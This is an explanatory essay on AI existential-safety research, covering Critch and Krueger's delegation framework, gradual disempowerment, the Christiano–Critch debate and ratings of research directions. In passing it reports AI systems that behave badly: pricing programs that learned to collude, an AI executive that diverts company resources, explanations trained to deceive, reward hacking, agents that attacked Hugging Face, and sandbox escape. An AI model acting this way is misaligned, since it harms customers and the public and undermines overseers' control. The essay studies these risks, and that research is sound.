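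They doubt that noticing the problem would be enough to solve it, because a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This protects people from poverty but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence voters and lawmakers. None of this has to be planned, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the process, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

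Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include only feedback loops that reinforce the danger, whereas people in real societies also organize and resist. Fear of advanced AI could itself cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

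This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but mainly to explain why these would stop working. Timing probably matters most. People have the most leverage early, when the worst harm is still hypothetical, and they may not be angry enough to use it until they have lost most of it. Conflict could also make things worse, for instance if a frightened government automated its army sooner.

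### Whether loyal AI systems would prevent this

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, asked why the shareholders of the companies in the production web lose out. If a company's AI system is loyal to its shareholders, it should hand over the profits when they ask for them. If food and oxygen run short, the shareholders will want those more than another factory, so the system should secure them. It should also warn the board and try to negotiate with the other companies, which are heading for the same disaster. A system that keeps its board content from day to day while using the company's resources for something else is misaligned. On this view, the production web is a failure of single/single delegation.

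Competition might not force companies to abandon people either, because supporting people could be cheap. Suppose the average company reinvests 99 percent of its income, while a more generous one reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the average company has grown 10,000-fold, the generous one has grown about 6,900-fold. It has lost less than a third of its share of the economy, and it can spend thousands of times as much on people as it did at the start.

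Carl Shulman, in the same debate, applied the argument to governments. He argued that loyal AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else were about to die. A handful of governments have most of the world's economic and military power, so they could agree on limits, bear the cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Such governments have regulated companies and invaded countries for much weaker reasons. He accepted that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the major powers.

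Critch replied that boards might knowingly give up some of this loyalty. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check what it wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels more and more. The system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one. In 2021, Critch thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that a race of this kind between cultures would cause human extinction this century. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at about 3 percent.

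Christiano and Critch disagree partly about words. Christiano calls the system in this example misaligned, whereas Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks each board chose to accept a little less of it. They also disagree about how strong competition is. Christiano thinks caring for people costs so little that companies can do it and still survive. Critch thinks even a small advantage from neglecting people could add up early on, before anyone considers the problem serious enough to call a meeting.

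Loyal AI advisers can also be wrong. In a variant of the flash war from the debate, each country's AI system sincerely recommends threats that it wrongly judges to be safe. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting. Asking more advisers might not reveal the mistake, because many of them could be copies of the same few models. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that near-identical agents failing together can look exactly like genuine agreement.

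The dispute is mainly about whether people lack warnings or the ability to act on them together. The divided response to the call for a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that warnings alone are not enough. Loyal AI systems could help with negotiations too, by drafting agreements and checking that everyone kept them, but they could also help each side look for ways to cheat.

Christiano's argument is persuasive against the scenario in which everyone dies, because shareholders and presidents also need oxygen to survive. It is much weaker against disempowerment, because an AI system can be perfectly loyal to its owner and do nothing for people who own nothing. If a few thousand people owned all the automated companies, their AI systems would protect them, and everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity.

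### Experiments with several AI systems

AI systems can harm outsiders even when they serve their owners well. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program learned by trial and error to maximize its own company's profit. The programs learned to keep prices high, although nobody told them to collude and they could communicate only through their prices. If one program cut its price, the other responded with a short price war, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The companies typically gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, at their customers' expense.

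Language models have had more trouble preserving a shared resource. In a 2024 experiment, Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave groups of five AI agents shared resources to manage for 12 simulated months. One was a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit. Each agent could have taken 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons would have grown back to 100. If each took 15 tons, only 25 would remain, and the stock would recover to 50, less than the 75 tons they had just caught.

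Most of the models used up the resource. Even the best one preserved it for all 12 months in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The agents did better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Current models would probably score higher, so the exact percentage is out of date.

These results don't settle the debate between Critch and Christiano. The fishing agents failed to protect even their own long-term interests, and Christiano could reasonably expect more capable systems to avoid that mistake. The pricing programs are more worrying, because better programs might collude more effectively. Their customers could still complain to a regulator, but this would help only if the regulator noticed the collusion.

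### Whether people could still stop it

The production web isn't prepotent under the unanimity clause for most of the story. In the version where banks adapt, governments can't shut down the companies without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them. But if everyone agreed to a shutdown, those people would be on the government's side. Until the web can defend its facilities against everyone, humanity has the power to stop it but doesn't use that power.

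Gradual disempowerment also begins with people failing to use power they still have. As long as people staff the armies and power stations, a united humanity could take back control, even if AI systems already make most of the decisions. Once armies and industry can run without people, uniting might no longer be enough, and nobody may be able to tell exactly when that point comes.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far the process has gone by tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. These would be useful warnings, but none would directly measure whether people could regain control. A retailer that let AI make 90 percent of its decisions would still be easy to close, and the full automation of a single army might matter more than that of all retailers.

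### Equilibria that people can survive

Companies can't easily escape a race if none of them gains by slowing down alone. Game theorists call a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior an *equilibrium*. The last of Critch and Krueger's twenty-nine research directions concerns *human-compatible equilibria*, stable patterns of behavior among AI systems that allow people to survive.

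Suppose two automated companies, A and B, take water from an aquifer that also supplies a city. The city has enough water only if both companies limit how much they take. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains itself | B drains the aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drains the aquifer | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by draining the aquifer, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore drain it, and the city runs out of water, although each company would have been better off if both had held back.

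This can change if the companies act through programs that can read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this idea *program equilibrium*. Suppose both use this program: "If the other company's program is identical to this one, restrain yourself. Otherwise, drain the aquifer." Both restrain themselves and get 3. If A switches to any other program, B's program drains the aquifer, and A gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, so the city keeps its water.

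The identity test is fragile because it fails if two programs differ by a single character, even when they behave the same way. Critch has shown that programs can also cooperate by looking for a proof that the other will cooperate, which doesn't require identical code. But nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave. The good outcome also isn't guaranteed, because there is another equilibrium in which both companies use a program that always drains the aquifer and neither gains by switching alone.

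More importantly, the companies' payoffs don't include the city's needs. Suppose both companies now get 5 if both drain the aquifer, while a company that drains it alone gets 6 and the other gets 0. The companies prefer draining together to restraint, and the better they are at cooperating, the more reliably the city runs dry. A fine of 4 for draining would make restraint an equilibrium again, because a company that drained alone would get 6 − 4 = 2 instead of the 3 it gets when both hold back. But draining together would also remain an equilibrium, since each company would get 1 and would get 0 if it stopped alone. A fine of 6 would leave restraint as the only equilibrium. Fines work only if someone can collect them, so people have to introduce them while they still have that power.

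Much of what keeps people from harming each other is unwritten agreement rather than code or law. *Social contract learning*, another of Critch and Krueger's research directions, aims to have AI systems learn and respect such agreements. For example, the farmers in a valley may all know roughly how much water each can take in a drought. Unless it had learned this custom, an AI system that maximized one farm's harvest within the law might take far more and leave less for the neighbors.

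Customs can be unfair, and a system that copied them faithfully would be unfair too. Customs also change. If AI systems eventually make most of the agreements in the valley, a new system that learns from the others might learn customs that leave people out. Someone would need to decide which agreements a system should learn from and how people could change them.

### Systems built to prevent extinction

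Critch and Krueger hope that collaboration between institutions will make somebody more likely to develop AI systems whose primary purpose is existential safety. Such a system could, for instance, monitor for new pathogens or warn governments that several harmless projects might be dangerous in combination.

Dangerous projects are rare, so most of the alarms would be false. Suppose a system monitors a million projects, 10 of which are dangerous, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the dangerous ones and 99.9 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10 dangerous projects and 1,000 harmless ones. Inspectors could visit all of these. But if the system could shut down projects by itself, about 99 percent of its shutdowns would be mistakes.

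Misuse could be worse than mistakes. A system that can find a secret laboratory anywhere can probably also find a secret meeting of dissidents. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might allow a state to prevent unrest, which would remove revolution as a last resort. A government could sincerely build the system to prevent extinction, and its successor could use it to stay in power forever, which would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense. The system would be safer if it could only report what it finds, to several governments at once, and if it were restricted to records that contain little political information, such as orders for synthetic DNA.

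### Rules and markets for AI agents

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Several recent proposals address parts of the problem by regulating how AI systems interact. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are meant to compete may collude, as the pricing programs did. Making agents better at cooperating should help with the first two problems but could easily make collusion worse.

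Tomašev and colleagues proposed sandboxed markets for AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general intelligence might first emerge from many specialized agents working together. The agents would trade in markets partly or completely sealed off from the rest of the economy, under audits and human oversight, and would build up reputations. If something went wrong, people could halt the market without interrupting the food supply. But agents earn their owners more money when they can act in the real economy, so owners will want to weaken that separation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also showed that a sandbox can have vulnerabilities its operators don't know about.

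Laws may change too slowly to keep up with such markets. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield have proposed *regulatory markets*, in which governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. Critch supports the idea as an agent-agnostic process that would protect people, since other regulators could take over if one failed. Competition could also weaken safety, because companies would rather hire a lenient regulator than a strict one. Governments would need to check the outcomes themselves and withdraw licenses from regulators that let companies cut corners.

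Governments could test arrangements like this before relying on them. The online post *system level safety evaluations* proposes using groups of AI agents to test how well institutions withstand coordinated attacks and whether a society under attack still reaches accurate beliefs. One group of agents could try to deceive or bribe a simulated regulator while another defended it. The regulator's designers would learn what to fix from any failure, but a pass would show only that the regulator could withstand the attacks those agents had tried.

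## Choosing research by its effect on existential safety

Researchers have to work out how to build regulatory markets, shared off switches and sealed markets for AI agents before anyone can rely on them. Critch and Krueger try to help people choose such research problems by asking how each of 29 research directions could raise or lower the chance of human extinction.

Critch and Krueger do not rank the research directions in their report. They chose examples from very different parts of AI research, including many that people would probably pursue anyway for other reasons. They also kept directions that could do harm, because leaving those out would have emptied the list. On the report's web page, Critch calls it very far from a final statement on how to achieve existential safety.

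### How the 29 directions fit together

Critch and Krueger sort the directions by the four cases of delegation, then by whether the work mainly helps people comprehend, instruct or control AI systems.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

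Nine of the 29 directions appear under cases with several principals. More than nine apply to such cases, because Critch and Krueger list each direction only under the earliest case it applies to. For example, transparency appears under single/single comprehension, although governments that share a system would also want to see how it works.

The order reflects how they expect discoveries to spread. Learning how one person can delegate to one system should help researchers with the two mixed cases, which should in turn help with multi/multi delegation. Comprehension should help with instruction, and both should help with control. But the earlier research doesn't replace the later research.

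Critch and Krueger assume this pattern without testing it. Some evidence suggests that progress doesn't spread by itself. Leading language models in 2026 followed one user well but often failed to keep their priorities stable when several users disagreed.

The entries for most directions have the same parts. The entry on calibrated confidence, which means that a system is right about 90 percent of the time when it says it is 90 percent sure, is a good example:

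- An analogy with people. Bob tells Alice that an investment has a 99 percent chance of doubling. She finds that only 65 percent of his earlier "over 95 percent" tips doubled, so she doesn't believe him.
- A scenario in which the work might prevent extinction. Developers could ask for the probability that a new system is prepotent before they deploy it, or make a system shut down when it is unsure that its decisions are safe.
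- Other directions that would benefit. A system that knows when it is unsure can ask people for help at the right moments.
- Existing work to build on, such as methods for measuring uncertainty in neural networks.
- Possible harms. The method might speed up AI development but fail for a system that can plan to deceive its assessors.

Critch and Krueger included the last part because computer scientists rarely wrote about the harm their work might do. They quote a 2018 proposal from the ACM Future of Computing Academy that peer reviewers should require papers to consider negative impacts as well as positive ones. The proposal compared computing to a medical profession that published the benefits of treatments but ignored the side effects.

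### When a discovery helps research but does harm

A discovery can be useful to researchers and still make the world more dangerous when companies deploy it. Suppose researchers find a way to make an AI system do exactly what its owner wants. This helps people who study settings with several owners and systems, because they can now assume that each system does what its owner wants. But a company might start selling the system right away. Ten electric utilities buy copies, and in a heat wave each one tells its system to secure as much power as possible. The systems all obey by hoarding the same scarce supply, and the regional grid fails. The developers never saw this failure because they tested the product with one owner at a time.

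Critch and Krueger call the first effect a research benefit and distinguish it from a deployment benefit, which in this case is negative. The distinction strengthens their case for studying multi/multi delegation early, though they don't conclude that people should avoid single/single research.

They also list three other harms that almost any single/single research could cause. Competing developers who think they have solved the problem may deploy sooner. Widespread reliance on very helpful systems may enfeeble humans. A method that works on weak systems, such as "just turn it off", may give false confidence about strong ones.

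### Transparency as a worked example

The first of the 29 directions, *transparency and explainability*, covers methods for inspecting an AI system's internal workings and explaining its decisions. Critch and Krueger compare it to the records businesses must keep for tax authorities, which make it harder to spend company money on crime. Similar records of an AI system's reasoning might reveal a dangerous plan before the system acts on it.

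Such methods are needed because AI systems fail in ways that people wouldn't expect from their own experience. In one experiment that Critch and Krueger cite, researchers trained an image classifier to 86 percent accuracy on pictures of 1,024 pixels each. Changing a single pixel was enough to make it misclassify about 68 percent of the pictures, with an average confidence of 73 percent in the wrong answers. Another team built a toy turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from almost every angle. A person wouldn't make these mistakes, so asking "what would I do in its place?" is a poor way to predict what an AI system will do.

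In the scenario for this direction, developers learn enough about a powerful system's inner workings to tell whether it is prepotent and misaligned before they deploy it. This would help prevent unrecognized prepotence and unrecognized misalignment, two of the routes to extinction. Developers could also inspect the AI-based security software that protects their laboratory, making theft or escape less likely.

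Early work by 2020 included tools that show what parts of a neural network respond to, and methods that explain a single decision by changing the inputs slightly and seeing which changes matter most. If an AI system refuses someone a loan, such a method might reveal that a slightly smaller debt would have reversed the decision while a slightly higher income wouldn't. But this explains only that one decision, and income might matter much more for the next applicant.

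Explanations in ordinary language are easier to understand but easier to get wrong. Critch and Krueger describe a method that sometimes produced after-the-fact rationalizations instead of the real basis for a decision. If developers reward a system for explanations that people find convincing, it will learn to be convincing even when it has made a mistake, which amounts to training it to deceive. People also tend to prefer simple explanations, but the true one may not be simple.

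Even accurate transparency methods could raise the risk. Engineers who can see what is wrong with a system can fix it, build a larger one, and repeat the process. If the methods stop working before systems become prepotent, they will have sped up the development of dangerous systems without helping anyone recognize them.

The case for transparency has become stronger since 2020, because tests of behavior alone can't settle METR's concern about concealed misbehavior. But the risk of speeding up development remains, and Critch and Krueger give no way to estimate which effect is larger.

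### Earlier research agendas

Critch and Krueger compare their report with five technical agendas published between 2014 and 2018. They find that none directly discusses existential risk, although *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) warns of "catastrophic damage" and similar worries underlie some of the others. Four of the five do not directly address systems that serve several principals. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does, but only on one reading of its section on law and ethics.

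*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a useful contrast because it is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from poor design. A cleaning robot can illustrate its five problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it hides the dirt instead of removing it.
- Scalable supervision: its owner can't check every job.
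- Safe exploration: it shouldn't find out by experiment what a wet mop does to an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Critch and Krueger accept the agenda's claim that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. But a list of accidents doesn't cover an army deliberately deploying a dangerous system, a race that leaves no time for testing, or two owners of a cleaning robot disagreeing about what it should clean.

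Researchers may be worried about existential risk even if their papers don't mention it. Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject. He later helped write a series of posts that presented many of the same problems in terms of existential risk. Leaving existential risk out of a paper may attract more researchers to the problems, but it gives them less reason to ask whether a method that prevents ordinary accidents would still work on a system that nobody could stop.

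### Critch's ratings

Critch was more willing to compare research areas when writing alone. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), he scored ten existing areas out of 10 on three criteria. *Helpfulness* is how much new contributions would improve existential safety, given that anyone can use them. *Educational value* is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from the area. *Neglect* is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, however popular the area is. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

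| Area | Principals | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Several | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (transparency and explainability) | One | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining people's preferences) | Several | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | One | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Several | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
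| Minimizing side effects | One | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (basic theory of agents and decisions) | None | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI systems together | None | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | None | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | One | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Critch ranks accountability and social choice so highly mainly because of what he calls *governance demands*, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects. For example, citizens might demand that an AI system for allocating hospital beds treat every region fairly. If nobody knows how to build such a system, its maker can dismiss the demand as unreasonable, but that is much harder if computer scientists have already published a working method. Critch therefore wants researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start working on solutions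 early, without exaggerating how complete those solutions are.

He expects that AI systems will eventually act too quickly for people to monitor, and that some of their governance will therefore have to be automated. Social choice could supply rules for automated governance on behalf of many people. Accountability research might help make technology companies accountable, along with their systems. Besides helping developers, interpretability can make it easier for rival countries to cooperate by letting them see what each other's systems are doing.

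Critch gives preference learning and robustness the lowest scores because companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on them. Retailers want to know what their customers like, and carmakers need cars that work in the rain. He thinks extra research in these areas mostly gets products released sooner. More controversially, he says the same about alignment research in its usual technical form, and he thinks this research would leave less time to negotiate treaties.

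Agent foundations scores low for a different reason. Critch thinks targeted work in the area could be extremely valuable, partly because people will delegate to AI systems so often. To be 55 percent sure that a million acts of delegation are all safe, people would need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one. But a deep understanding of decisions could also help someone manipulate the public. As one reviewer complained, the table doesn't distinguish areas that do little from those that could do both great good and great harm.

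The three areas with several principals average 7 for helpfulness, and the other seven average about 3.6. But the number of principals doesn't fully determine the score, since interpretability has only one principal and ties for first place.

The best choice also changes as other people enter a field. Suppose a funder multiplies Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect, which he doesn't combine himself. In 2020, accountability gets 56, interpretability 48 and agent foundations 24. With his forecasts for 2030, accountability is still first with 40, but interpretability falls to 16, behind agent foundations at 21. A funder who followed the 2020 ranking for ten years could pay for work that others would have done anyway.

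### Whether the scheme measures anything

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, highlighted Critch and Krueger's report in issue 103 of his *Alignment Newsletter* but left the 29 directions out of his summary. He explained in a comment on *AI research considerations for human existential safety* that including them would have made the summary too long, and that he thought the introduction and categories were more important on average. That seems fair, since the categories are useful even to somebody who would choose quite different directions.

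Shah was more critical of Critch's ratings. He liked the essay as an account of how technical work could prepare for future governance, but wasn't convinced that such work was the best way to improve existential safety. He also disagreed with Critch about which risks are larger. Shah had put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10 percent without special effort by people concerned about the long-term future, and he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope. He also argued that preference learning helps meet governance demands. For example, if a law forbids chatbots to deceive people into thinking they are human, somebody has to turn that rule into a training signal.

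Paul Christiano made a similar objection. He thought most of the unusual conclusions depended on Critch's estimates of how large various risks were, and said an argument about the risks' relative size would do most to change his mind. Neither the essay nor the 2020 report provides one. Critch and Krueger call their own method "highly rudimentary" and present it mainly as an illustration of how to discuss risks and benefits.

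Suppose publishing a discovery would lower the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points if research on multi/multi delegation caught up before anyone deployed the discovery, and raise that chance by 3 points otherwise. Publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of catching up is above 60 percent. Critch and Krueger identify both effects, but a funder would have to guess all three numbers. Their scheme is therefore better for finding overlooked harms than for deciding between two reasonable projects.

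Part of the dispute is about what makes companies release a product. Suppose a company scores its AI system for reliability and speed and releases it when the two add up to 100. Without new research, it releases a system with 60 for reliability and 40 for speed. Christiano expects that better methods for reliability might lead it to release one with 70 and 30 instead, which is safer. Critch thinks reliability is nearly the only thing that matters to the company and that it will release the system as soon as reliability reaches 60, so the research only brings the date forward.

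The events of 2026 support Christiano more than Critch on this point. Companies had strong incentives to make their systems do what people want, but those incentives had not produced enough alignment to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, so 1 out of 10 looks too low for work that would help. The attack also gives some support to Critch's concern about interactions, because the agents worked together.

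Christiano also doubted that serving several principals requires so much separate research. He argued that if AI systems can serve one person, companies and governments can use them too, through their existing institutions. Critch replied that making everyone more powerful doesn't make society safer, just as giving every driver a faster car doesn't reduce accidents. He wants systems that outsiders can see are fair and beneficial, and that fit into society for that reason.

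Another commenter, Koen Holtman, questioned whether a lack of technical research is holding back governance. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, where regulators could inspect records of every step in development and keep a product off the market. He argued that they could do the same for powerful AI without any new algorithms. Later laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks mostly support his view. But regulators also need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and tests for that are still inadequate, so Critch's argument is stronger for some governance demands than for others.

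Some governance demands are also bad. Daniel Filan pointed out that large companies can capture their regulators and get rules that mainly keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should help only with legitimate demands, so they have to judge which demands are legitimate.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, suggested that a better comparison would need to estimate how fast each kind of research would progress by default, how hard it is, how much it depends on the others, and how bad the outcome would be if it fell behind. Most effort should go first to aligning a single system if that is hard and everything else depends on it, but if companies will solve that problem anyway, the money is better spent on research on relations between many people and systems.

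### The same choice in 2025 and 2026

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. These roughly correspond to comprehension, instruction and control. However, its main categories don't separate research by the number of principals, so a funder could support work in all three without supporting any on systems that several governments share.

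Two other agendas from 2025 pay more attention to relations between people or between systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes questions about an international off switch, and a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues covers multi-agent risks. The agents in that report may have different owners, which is a separate problem from several owners sharing one system.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how much safety research concerns several principals. The share in Critch and Krueger's list only reflects what they chose to include, and a count of papers would depend heavily on how one classified work such as interpretability, which helps with every kind of delegation. A funder could still learn something by asking applicants how many people and AI systems they expect will be involved when their method is used, and whether they have tested it with that many.
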